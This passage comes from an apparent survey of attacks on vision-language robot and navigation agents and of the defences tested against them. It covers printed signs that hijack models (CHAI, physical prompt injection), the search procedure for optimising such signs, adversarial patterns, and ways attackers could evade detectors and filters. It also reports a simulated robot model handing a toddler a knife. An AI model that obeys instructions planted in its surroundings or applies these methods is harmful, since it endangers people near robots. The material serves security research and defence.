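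An agent can often still navigate with some poor pictures as long as others are clear. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred part of the picture memory of CorrectNav, a VLM-based agent, and left the current view untouched. The success rate fell from 55.97% to 50.00% when half of the stored pictures were blurred, and to 35.82% when 90% were. AdvNav's pattern covers the current picture and every earlier one, so the agent has no clear pictures to use. MapGPT also keeps photographs of places it has seen but not yet visited and sends them to the VLM again at later steps, so disturbed pictures can influence its plans for a long time.

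These losses can't be compared directly with an attack success rate. A benchmark applies one fault at a chosen severity and reports the net change in success, while AdvNav gets up to 200 tries to find a disturbance that makes a particular episode fail. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) also chose a high severity as a deliberate stress test, darkening its pictures by about 80%, which few lit rooms would match. Still, NaVid's average loss of 38% is not far below the 50% that a dedicated search achieved against HAMT, so much of the danger from a degraded camera view exists even without an attacker.

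Newer general-purpose models may not solve the problem for prompted agents, because they still misunderstand their surroundings when the view is clear. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models as controllers of a simulated robot in everyday situations chosen to bring out failures. The models nearly always behaved safely when the same situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

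## Printed signs that a robot reads as instructions

AdvNav needs a long search to find a harmful pattern, but an attacker may only have to hang up a plainly worded sign to mislead a model that can read. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied such signs in *CHAI*, a paper for the 2026 security conference SaTML. GPT-4o gave the answer the attacker wanted for 71% to 91% of drone and driving pictures that were not used to design the signs, and for about 90% of pictures from a small car indoors. InternVL2.5, an open model, was harder to mislead. The car test did not include the other sensors and safety checks that could stop a vehicle from acting on a bad answer.

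### Why a model may follow words in a picture

An agent like MapGPT gives its VLM a written task and a set of camera pictures. Burbano and colleagues write the model's calculation as

y = f_L(f_V(I), f_T(p))

Here p is the written task and I is the picture. The functions f_T and f_V turn p and I into embeddings, and the language model f_L computes the answer y from both. Nothing in this calculation marks p as an order and I as evidence. If the picture shows a sign and the image encoder preserves its wording, the language model receives two texts, and it has been trained to carry out requests. No fixed rule makes it ignore a request on a wall, so whether it does depends on what it has learned from examples.

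Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew text on images instructing the model to drop the user's task and do another. GPT-4V switched tasks in 15.8% of cases. They found that the attack requires a model that is good at both recognising characters and following instructions, so a more capable model can be easier to mislead this way. HAMT, whose image encoder was trained on ImageNet, probably can't understand a sign, though the sign's visual pattern could still disturb it.

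### False labels, false claims and false orders

Researchers first described a simpler error, in which a written word outweighs an object's appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with discovering it in CLIP in 2021. The error probably occurs because the captions CLIP learned from often repeat the words on a package or shop front, so the word "table" in a picture moves the picture's embedding closer to that of the phrase "table". A robot using a CLIP-based map to find a table might then drive to a chair with the word "table" on a note attached to it. The study also cites a test called SCAM, in which misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 VLMs by an average of 26 percentage points.

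*SceneTAP* (2024) describes a method that chooses misleading words and places them where they fit the scene. On three open models, the attack success rate averaged 56.58%, compared with 26.04% for unaltered pictures, so ordinary mistakes could account for almost half of the recorded successes. On ChatGPT-4o, the rate rose by about 18 points to 33.79%.

A written order works differently. The model can recognise the chair correctly and still do what the note on it tells it to do.

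CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", but its three main tasks involve different errors, and only the sign in the driving task is plainly a command. That sign has an order to make a manoeuvre. In the drone landing task, the sign describes a dangerous roof as safe. In the third task, a drone searches for a police car, and the attacker puts a police label on an ordinary car.

### How CHAI chooses the words and colours

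The attacker in this study has no access to the robot, its software or the model's weights. They need to know the robot's task and the standing instructions its model receives, and they need to be able to send test pictures to the same model. Anyone could buy access to GPT-4o. The standing instructions are harder to get, although Burbano and colleagues argue that product documentation and leaks often reveal them.

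The search for a sign starts with the wording. GPT-4 receives a description of the vehicle, the target model's instructions, the attacker's goal and a word limit, and generates a short phrase. A program pastes the phrase onto several pictures in high-contrast colours, runs the target model on them to get its decision, and feeds the result back to GPT-4, which generates another phrase. The researchers stopped at ten phrases per task.

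The program then searches for the best combination π of phrase and colours:

max over π of Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ ]

Here g pastes the sign into picture Iᵢ, f is the target model, and tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The program first tests a random sample in which all combinations are equally likely. It then makes combinations similar to the best ones more likely in the next sample, and repeats this for a limited number of rounds. One sign has to work on all the pictures, because the attacker can't know exactly where the robot's camera will be.

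The method could also tune the sign's font, size and position, but the experiments varied only the phrase and the colours because every extra variable requires more queries. The researchers marked by hand the places in the drone pictures where a sign could hang.

A sign's colours can apparently determine whether it misleads a model. In one driving scene, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a one-word sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. GPT-4o's answers vary, so this difference could be due to chance. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the wording matters most, and the researchers don't yet know why appearance sometimes makes the difference. Optimising the signs with InternVL's weights gave essentially the same results as searching without them.

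### Results on drone and driving pictures

The landing and search pictures came from simulators, and the driving pictures were real photographs from nuScenes, a public dataset. Burbano and colleagues collected "over one hundred" pictures across six sets, so most sets probably hold a few dozen at most. They used three sets to design the signs and the other three to test them on new scenes.

The attack success rate here is the share of pictures for which the model gives the attacker's answer. It includes pictures for which the model would have given that answer anyway, so each figure needs to be compared with the rate without a sign:

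| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI, design pictures | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.25% | 72.75% | 71.38% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| Police-car search, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.00% | 92.00% | 91.00% |
| Police-car search, InternVL | 14.50% | 42.50% | 92.50% | 66.50% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% | 81.92% |
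| Driving, InternVL | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% | 51.25% |

The last column is the most trustworthy because the sign could not have been chosen for happening to work on those pictures. GPT-4o was no harder to mislead on new pictures than on the design pictures, but InternVL was, especially in the police-car search. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reads well enough to understand a sign even when its colours don't suit the scene.

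InternVL gave the attacker's answer for 51.25% of the new driving pictures with the sign and 33.08% without any sign. The paper reports a margin of about 15 points for both figures, so the sign may have had little effect.

Press accounts quote somewhat different numbers. UC Santa Cruz gives success rates of up to 95.5% for the police-car search, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeats them. All three appear in the paper's introduction, but only the driving figure matches the results table, which lists about 92% for the police-car search and 72.75% for landing. The slides that Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) presented on *CHAI* at the conference also give 92% as the highest rate. The differences are small, but all these figures come from the design pictures. The driving test also involved no moving car, since the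 driving system, DriveLM, only chose an action for each set of photographs.

In a closed-loop simulator, a drone acting on GPT-4o's answers always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign on the roof with debris claimed that landing there was safe, the drone went to that roof in 92% of runs, as The Decoder correctly reported. The sign worked from changing heights and angles, but all runs used the same two roofs and flight path, so they don't show how well it would work in another place.

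### The comparison with SceneTAP

Burbano and colleagues describe CHAI as up to ten times as effective as SceneTAP. The tenfold difference applies to GPT-4o in the landing task, where SceneTAP hardly worked. SceneTAP reached 77% with GPT-4o in the police-car search. With InternVL in the driving task, CHAI and SceneTAP differ by 7 points, which is well within the stated margins.

SceneTAP designs a separate sign for each picture in one attempt, while CHAI tests many signs on the target model but has to use one sign for all pictures. When the researchers let CHAI design a separate sign for each landing picture, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof for 84.35% of those pictures but only 48.44% of new ones. A sign tailored to one view is therefore a poor choice against a moving robot.

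The researchers also tried a patch without words in the landing task, but on a different model, LLaVA-1.6, so the results are not directly comparable with those for the signs. The patch succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the picture and in 40% when it covered 64%.

### Other languages, rain and real traffic signs

In the driving scenes that Burbano and colleagues show, signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mix of Spanish and English all led the model to turn left. An attacker could therefore choose a language that people nearby don't understand. These examples don't establish how often such signs work.

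Simulated rain did not reliably make the signs less effective. In the police-car search, their success rate against GPT-4o fell from 91% to about 80%, but against InternVL it rose from 66.5% to 76.5%. In the landing task, the rate against InternVL also rose, from about 52% to 62.5%. Rain may have made the roofs and cars harder to recognise while leaving the large letters readable, or the rates may vary by about 10 points from one test to the next.

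In another example, the attacker's sign hung near a real stop sign. GPT-4o stopped when only the stop sign was present, but chose to turn left when the attacker's sign was there too.

### The test with a small car

For the physical test, the researchers used a small robotic car with a front camera in the halls of a university building. They printed the signs on paper and placed them either on another small vehicle or beside the route, and they varied the lighting and positions:

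| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| On another vehicle | 87.76% | 54.29% |
| Beside the route | 92.50% | 42.14% |

The press figure of over 87% is correct for GPT-4o but not for InternVL. The result shows that the wording can still work after being printed, and despite poor light and lens distortion.

The comparison is flawed because, for the tests without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs instead of using blank or harmless signs. Part of the difference may come from the extra object rather than the words. The researchers also don't report how many pictures they tested. Still, a blank sign seems unlikely to explain an increase of more than 80 points, especially since GPT-4o referred to the sign's wording when it explained a decision.

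The success rate is based on the model's answers to camera pictures, not on collisions. A moving car would query the model several times as it approached an obstacle, and a single correct answer might be enough to stop it. With the sign on the other vehicle, if the car made five queries and the answers were independent, GPT-4o would get all five wrong in 52% of cases and InternVL in 5%. Consecutive pictures look alike, so the true rates would probably be higher. A fast car would have time for fewer queries and less room to brake after a correct answer.

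The test also left out safeguards that many robots have. A laser scanner detects an obstacle whatever is written on it, and a conventional planner can stop the robot from driving into it. However, the planner would give little protection against a sign that sends a delivery robot down the wrong corridor, because every move is physically safe.

### Signs aimed at navigation agents

CHAI's attacker knows the robot's task. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. Their signs address the model by name because, in a small preliminary test, all four models obeyed a written order that used their assigned name and none obeyed an order addressed to someone else.

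Ling and colleagues tested ten models in two simulators, Habitat for indoor scenes and Embodied City for streets. In the navigation task, the model had to choose movements towards a destination. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 90% of the time indoors and 98% in the city. The rates were lower for the larger Llama 3.2 model, at 71% and 73%, and much lower for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 29% and 31%. They suggest that Haiku was worse at reading text in pictures. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, attacks on six models succeeded 80% to 98% of the time.

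These figures probably overstate the danger, because an attack counted as successful if a chosen word from the sign appeared anywhere in the answer. If the word was "stop", an answer such as "the sign tells me to stop, but I will continue" would count. The main results table also omits scenes without a sign, so it doesn't show how often the word would have appeared anyway.

The effect of distance is clearer because the scoring was the same throughout. In the indoor simulator, GPT-4o's rate was 98% when the object with the text filled 13% of the picture. It fell to 73% when the object filled 5% and to 38% when it filled 3%. At the same sizes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 98% to 31% and then to zero. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a 4:3 picture, an A3 sheet fills 13% of the picture at about 57 centimetres and 3% at about 1.2 metres. A small notice may therefore work only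 on a robot passing right beside it, and an attacker would need a poster to affect one across a lobby.

There is even less physical evidence for other text attacks. Liu and colleagues list PINA, an attack on navigation agents, and a study of instructions planted in the surroundings, both tested only in simulation. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robot teams, added the attacker's text directly to the language model's list of observations. The researchers acknowledge that their results are an upper bound, because a camera and text recognition would introduce errors. A sign could also cause harm without giving an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) looks for text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long.

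### When models ignore the text

The most carefully controlled follow-up, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), concerns a robot arm. The researchers photographed a table holding fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note in front of the baskets. Three models had to decide which object to pick up and where to put it. The researchers tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, each with three table layouts and three versions of the command. They repeated each combination ten times per model, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the choice the note called for.

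Overall, the notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never led to a wrong choice of the kind an attacker would want. The type of note mattered a great deal. This table gives the range over the three versions of the command:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to come from the system, an operator or a safety rule | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
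| Contradicts the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| States a new sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Looks like an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Printed signs with new sorting rules worked only when the command already contained a rule for the attacker to replace. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable overall when the command stated its rule most explicitly.

The number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so repeating each picture ten times adds little information. Each model's result depends mainly on the 20 notes, so a different set could have given a quite different average.

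In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the note and knowingly deferred to it. But the answer format put the explanation after the choice, so the model may have been justifying a decision it had already made.

They attribute Qwen's resistance mainly to inattention to text in the scene, which an attacker might overcome with a more prominent note. But Qwen also seems to have rejected notes it had read. Based on their percentages, it mentioned the note in about 435 trials and obeyed it in 90 of those, or 21%. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Some of the mentions may concern weak notes that no model obeyed, but inattention alone can't explain Qwen's result.

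If resistance came only from poor reading, signs would become more effective as models improved. But Qwen3-VL, a recent model by the standards of these studies, was the most resistant of the three, which suggests that a model can learn to read a note without obeying it. None of the studies of printed signs described here tested a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the latest models have learned this.

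### A failure to see, or a failure to separate data from orders?

Researchers disagree about why signs mislead models, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. The problem may lie in perception, with the printed word changing how the model identifies an object. This fits the original findings on CLIP and perhaps the police-car search. In that case, developers would have to train image encoders to give less weight to words on objects, or cover the text before the image reaches the model.

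*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) instead attributes such attacks to the fact that language models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions. On this view, a better image encoder would not help and might make the attacks more effective by making the sign easier to read. The model would have to learn to take orders only from the operator. The Decoder reports that OpenAI doubts developers can ever rule out such attacks completely.

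The small-car test supports this second explanation. GPT-4o described the vehicle in front and the risk of a collision, which suggests that it had recognised what mattered in the scene, but it then advised driving on because of the sign.

However, GPT-4o's explanation in the landing task doesn't fit either view well. It cited a clear indication of safety on the dangerous roof and the lack of one on the other roof, which looked empty. The sign gave no order, and GPT-4o used it as information, as a model should if only the operator may give orders, but it wrongly believed the sign. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which robots' models often treat text in their surroundings as the truth rather than as a claim from an unknown source. Even a model that separated data from orders perfectly would need to check such claims against what else it can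 see.

A robot can't simply ignore text, because it may need to read words such as "POLICE" on a car or "STOP" on a traffic sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works only where a known group of people, such as the members of a household, may give orders. Burbano and colleagues argue that robots should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate given their physical situation, surroundings and task.

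That judgement would catch an order to drive into a wall, but an indoor robot will also meet false signs that are plausible. A notice that a corridor is closed looks the same whether the building manager or an attacker put it up. To tell the two apart, the robot would need information from outside the picture, such as a list of current closures.

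## Defences tested so far

Researchers have tested far fewer defences than attacks, and mostly on stored pictures or on decisions based on a single image. One exception is NavTrust, in which Jiang and colleagues trained a navigation agent on dark, blurred and partly blocked camera pictures. The agent then coped well with such pictures in simulation and did somewhat better than before on a real robot. The team did not test it against pictures that an attacker had optimised.

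### Using noise to find altered pictures

The attack on LM-Nav replaces pictures in the robot's store with versions that look the same but have different embeddings. Islam and colleagues, who designed the attack, also propose a detector. It adds faint Gaussian noise to a picture and measures how far the picture's CLIP embedding moves. The embedding moves much further for an altered picture than for an ordinary one, where it hardly moves.

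To test the detector, the researchers altered the front and rear pictures at all 278 nodes of one graph and compared them with the originals. The two groups differed clearly at noise standard deviations from 0.0000001 to 0.002. They chose 0.00001 and flagged a node if the difference exceeded 0.203. The detector's accuracy was 96.3%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of altered nodes it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.961.

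The paper does not list detection and false-alarm rates separately, but these two figures almost determine them. If r is the detection rate, a is the false-alarm rate, and half of the nodes are altered, then

accuracy = (r + 1 − a) / 2

F1 = 2r / (r + a + 1)

The reported values fit only if r is about 93% and a is about 1% or less, so nearly all the errors were missed alterations.

A real attack would alter only a few nodes, so even rare false alarms would matter more. If an attacker altered 5 of the 278 nodes and the false-alarm rate was 1%, the detector would raise about three false alarms along with four or five correct ones. The operator could not tell them apart by eye, because the altered pictures look normal, but could record the flagged places again. The detector leaves the pictures unchanged and needs only extra runs of the encoder, which a robot with a stored map can do in advance.

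The threshold may not suit other robots. Islam and colleagues appear to have chosen it on the same graph they used for the test, and they warn that the useful range of noise may differ between datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the detector's noise is about 1/400 of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Saving a picture in such a file rounds its values by about 0.001 on average, or 100 times that noise. Islam and colleagues do not say whether they saved the altered pictures this way, so it is unclear whether the alterations would survive the rounding.

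The result probably does not apply to painted objects. A camera adds far more noise than the detector does, so a pattern on a chair can work only if the embedding stays close to the attacker's target despite that noise. A successful physical attack would therefore lack the unusual sensitivity that the detector measures. An attacker with access to the stored files could also remove this sensitivity by optimising each alteration over many noisy copies, as Athalye and colleagues did for their printed objects. Islam and colleagues did not test their detector against such an attacker.

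### Cleaning the camera picture

A robot could also distort each picture slightly before its VLM processes it, to try to break the attacker's pattern while leaving the objects recognisable. Xie and colleagues tested five such changes against the repainted objects of their Adversarial Object Fusion attack. They sheared the pictures by up to 16 degrees, scaled them to 80%, added Gaussian noise with a strength of 0.1, and raised or lowered the brightness by 50%.

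The paper reports that the attack remained effective under all five changes. Shearing and noise weakened it most, and changing the brightness weakened it less. This makes sense because a change in brightness affects the pattern and the rest of the chair alike, whereas shearing moves the pattern relative to the encoder's fixed grid of patches. The paper gives no percentages, so it is unclear how effective the attack remained.

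It also does not report how well the VLM recognised unaltered objects after the same changes. Adding noise could itself greatly impair the robot's recognition and navigation. If a strength of 0.1 means a tenth of the brightness range, the noise typically changes each brightness value by about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. Gaussian noise was one of the most harmful disturbances in Li and Jiang's tests of MapGPT, although they searched for its worst form.

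Attackers can prepare for a known image-cleaning step with little loss of effectiveness. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, optimised faint pixel changes against an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL. In one version, they added a penalty for any part of the change that JPEG compression, a common cleaning method, would remove. The agent followed the attacker's misleading goal in 94.2% of cases both with and without the penalty. These figures alone do not establish that the attack survives compression.

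### Encoders trained on attacked pictures

Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to remove the weakness from the encoder itself. During training, a program repeatedly searches for the small pixel change that does the most harm, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that harm. Two methods for CLIP, TeCoA (2022) and FARE (2024), define harm differently.

TeCoA uses labelled pictures and trains the encoder to match an attacked picture of a dog with the phrase for "dog" rather than with the phrase for another category. FARE needs no labels. It minimises

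L(θ) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the encoder being trained, x is a picture, and δ is a change of at most ε to each pixel value. The new encoder learns to give the attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one. A VLM built on the original encoder can therefore use the new one without further training.

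Both methods lose some accuracy on clean pictures, because the encoder has to ignore fine distinctions that a small change could imitate. TeCoA can lose more on categories outside its training set, since its training objective uses only the labels in that set.

The protection depends heavily on ε. TeCoA's original version used 1/255 and FARE used 2/255 or 4/255, while Adversarial Object Fusion changes values by up to 32/255 and the attack on HAMT by up to about 76/255. A patch or a printed sign can turn a white pixel black. Training against small changes does not specifically prepare the encoder for such large ones. Raising ε to match them is not safe, because a change that large can turn a picture of a chair into a picture of a table, which should get a different embedding.

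Lighting changes most pixel values by more than a few steps, but it does so smoothly, unlike the worst-case patterns used in training. A sign poses a different problem because the encoder may read it correctly. If a VLM follows the words "turn left", a more stable embedding of those words will not help.

The method best suits the attack on LM-Nav, because the attack makes small alterations and LM-Nav uses CLIP directly. A system such as VLMaps would need more work, because LSeg has its own image encoder, which developers would have to fine-tune separately. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that VLMs with adversarially trained encoders described attacked pictures better, but this evidence comes from still pictures rather than routes. A robot combines many pictures, so a modest gain on each could prevent many navigation errors, or very few if the attacker's pattern still works from most angles.

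### Agents trained on degraded pictures

Jiang and colleagues tested training methods on part of R2R using ETPNav, a navigation system that follows written instructions with a colour camera and a depth sensor. The first method, data augmentation, mixes clean pictures with artificially degraded ones during training. In one version the fault can change from frame to frame, and in another it stays the same for a whole episode. A third version shows the agent the faults it handles worst more often.

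They also trained a student agent to match the actions, action probabilities and internal features of an agent that had already learned to handle degraded pictures. Finally, they added adapters, small extra layers that correct the encoder's output while the original weights stay fixed.

The table shows the average share of its normal success rate that ETPNav kept under eight colour-camera faults and four depth-sensor faults:

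| Training method | Camera faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fault varies by frame | 89% | 67% |
| Same fault for a whole episode | 92% | 72% |
| The same, with the worst faults more often | 93% | 73% |
| Same fault for a whole episode, more severe | 94% | 75% |
| Student trained by a hardened agent | 93% | 85% |
| Adapters | 33% | 89% |

Jiang and colleagues report a starting point of 62% for depth faults, so every method helped. The text gives no matching figure for camera faults, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The adapters for the colour camera clearly failed, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to an incompatibility with ETPNav's image encoder.

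Small differences between the other methods mean little, because variation between test runs could easily account for a gap of one or two points in the table. For instance, when motion blur lasted throughout each episode, the agent succeeded in 66% of episodes, slightly more than the 65% it normally achieved with clear pictures.

The results also do not show whether the extra training lowered success with clean pictures. The percentages in the table are all consistent with dividing by 65%, ETPNav's normal success rate before that training. If training lowered the success rate to 60% with clean pictures, an agent that solved 60% of episodes whatever the condition of its camera would still score 92%. Jiang and colleagues state that the depth adapters preserve clean performance, but they give no clean success rate for any of the trained versions.

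On a real robot in a laboratory, ETPNav needed 25 steps to reach its goal with clear pictures, 50 in low light with sensor noise, and 52 when frames went black. After training with data augmentation, it needed 42 steps in low light and 46 with black frames. The training removed about a third of the extra steps in low light and a fifth of those caused by black frames. The paper gives one step count per condition, so the variation between runs is unknown.

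This training should help most against attacks that resemble the practised faults, such as a dimmed room. It may also help against AdvNav's haze, which likewise stays the same for a whole episode. But an attacker can choose a pattern the agent has never practised with, and Jiang and colleagues list adaptive attacks as future work. Training on furniture with optimised colours would match the attack on HAMT more closely, but it would take much longer, because each texture is slow to compute and would have to be recomputed as the agent improved.

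### Checking labels against other views and sensors

*VLM Navigation Object Fusion*, an entry in the AI testing company Promptfoo's catalogue of weaknesses, suggests that a robot compare an object's identity and position across several views or independent sensors before updating its map. If the labels disagree, the robot should stop or ask for confirmation. The entry reports no test of this defence.

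Comparing views should catch a pattern that works from only one direction, because the robot would label the object "table" from the front and "chair" from the side. It is much less suited to Adversarial Object Fusion, which is designed to produce the same wrong label from every side. Comparing the labels from two different VLMs looks more promising, since that attack became much weaker when Xie and colleagues moved it to an agent with another VLM. An attacker who knew both models could optimise against them together, but that would be harder. Either check would delay the robot whenever its labels for an ordinary object disagreed.

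A depth sensor can help check the VLM's labels, because paint does not change a chair's shape. If the VLM labels an object as a table but the sensor detects a tall backrest, the label may be wrong and the robot should re-examine the object. This requires part of the system to recognise objects by shape, but many robots use depth only to measure distances.

The second sensor can also fail. VLFM coped best of all the agents with faults in the colour camera, but its success rate fell from 50% to 0% when Jiang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to its depth data. L3MVN's fell from 50% to 2%. ETPNav lost only three points on RxR and WMNav six, so the outcome depends on how an agent uses depth. WMNav, for example, makes its decisions mainly from colour pictures and uses depth to locate what it has recognised. An agent that needs both sensors to be correct can fail if either one does, but comparing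 them should let it detect that one is wrong.

Giving all the readings to one language model does not provide such a check. *RIPA* (2026) tested attacks on robots that run ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, and are controlled by a language model. One attack, which inserted false lidar readings into the model's description of its surroundings, succeeded every time. In one case, seven of the eight directions around the robot falsely registered as blocked while the way ahead was clear. *RIPA* concludes that current controllers of this type do not check whether their sensors agree with each other or with earlier readings. A separate program would have to do this and be able to overrule the model.

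A collision-avoidance layer is the simplest program of this kind. It takes distances from lidar, depth or bumper sensors and stops the robot before it hits something, regardless of the VLM's output. If it uses the raw distances rather than the map's labels, it should prevent collisions with a repainted table and with the vehicle ahead in the CHAI car test. That test did not include such a layer, so this benefit has not been measured.

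The layer does not stop an agent from going to the wrong destination, because the path there is free of obstacles, and it classifies an agent that has stopped beside a recoloured sofa as safe. Its main side effect is unnecessary stops, which an attacker could cause without fooling any model, for instance by putting a box in the way.

The robot needs to check where it is to catch a wrong destination. It could compare its position with a floor plan, or look for a second landmark that should be near the first. For example, a robot sent to a sink could look for a tap and a worktop nearby. This check is also a proposal, and it would not help in an unfamiliar building where the robot does not yet know which objects are near each other.

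### Making CLIP ignore written words

A note with the word "table" can make CLIP misidentify a chair. Defences against this reduce the effect of written words on the picture's embedding. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three earlier defences. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with misleading words and then blends the new weights with the original ones. Defense-Prefixes leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a learned token before each category name.

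More recent methods act on the parts of the encoder that process written words. According to *Not What You Asked For*, researchers have traced the problem to certain attention heads in CLIP's later layers. Attention heads pass information from one part of the picture to another, and these carry information about written words into the final embedding. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds such heads and suppresses them while the model runs, without retraining it.

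*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figures. Its method scores each attention head by how much information about text it carries, using no labelled examples, and suppresses the heads with high scores. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading words, it improved object recognition by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on general pictures fell by at most 1%. The gain for a particular robot's encoder could be much smaller than 46.9%.

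*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a similar change to the image encoders of several large VLMs. It reports that the models then answered questions about pictures containing misleading text much more accurately.

For a robot, the most important drawback is losing the ability to read genuine signs, which the 1% loss does not measure. The robot could keep two encoders, one that reads and one that does not, and use the second to identify furniture. The defence also covers only one type of attack. It does not address repainted surfaces, which do not rely on written words, and an attacker might get around it with a symbol, or with lettering that other heads can still process.

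### Separating signs from orders

A filter on the user's instruction is easier to build than a filter on signs. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each instruction in a standard form and remove misleading phrases. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 raised the share of normal performance that agents kept under altered instructions by 14 percentage points for NaVid, 20 for Uni-NaVid and 32 for ETPNav. But this filter runs only once, before the robot sets off, and does not receive camera images, so it cannot detect a misleading sign in the corridor.

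Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against the printed notes that misled their sorting robot. Warning the model about such text in its prompt was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A two-stage check of the decision was 85% to 100% effective, and covering all text before the picture reached the model was 100% effective. Covering text does little harm when a robot sorts fruit into coloured baskets, because it doesn't need to read anything, but a delivery robot would be unable to read room numbers. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but an attacker can reword the note to get around it. Covering text stops it from influencing the model, unless the program that finds the text misses it.

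Chang and colleagues tried to keep useful text while rejecting misleading text. In their system, one model, the observer, lists any instructions it finds in the picture. A second model, the judge, decides whether to follow the user or give priority to the text as a safety notice. A third then makes the plan. The table shows how often the plan moved closer to what the text asked for than to what the user asked for:

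| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Misleading text, observer only | Misleading text, observer and judge | Helpful text, no defence | Helpful text, observer and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 29.1% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
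| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 never followed misleading text in pictures, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful text. Its resistance therefore came from disregarding text in pictures generally, and a robot that did the same would drive past a genuine warning.

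Adding only the observer made six of the seven models more likely to follow misleading text. The observer turns words in the picture into plain text, which is probably harder for a planner to distinguish from an instruction. Because better reading made most of the models easier to mislead, this result supports the view that misleading signs work when models fail to separate data from instructions. With only the judge, Gemini and Claude ignored almost all text, whether or not it was helpful.

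The combined defence did well on both measures for every model except DeepSeek-VL, but these results almost certainly come from an agent that edits photographs rather than one that navigates. The judge's success rates all fit a total of 250 cases, the size of the paper's image-editing test. The helpful text consisted of notices such as a copyright warning, and the misleading text asked for a different or unsafe edit. Chang and colleagues report that the defence also worked in a physical deployment, but it needs several model calls for each decision, and a moving robot may not have time for them.

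An attacker could adapt by writing a plausible false notice, such as one about a closed corridor, which the judge cannot distinguish from a real one. The defence may make this attack more dangerous, because GPT-5 followed helpful notices in 3.7% of cases without the defence and 97% with it.

Burbano and colleagues proposed three further defences against signs like those in CHAI but did not test them. A filter could check the picture for text, the model's answer for evidence of an injected command, or both. Developers could also train VLMs to disregard commands in pictures. Third, they could adapt provable defences against patches, which guarantee a correct answer as long as the patch stays below a certain size. A sign covers only part of the picture, so a similar guarantee may be possible. If a robot covered each part of the picture in turn and always reached the same decision, no single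 small sign could be responsible for it. But a genuine stop sign is also a small part of the picture, so a defence that ignores anything of that size would ignore it too.

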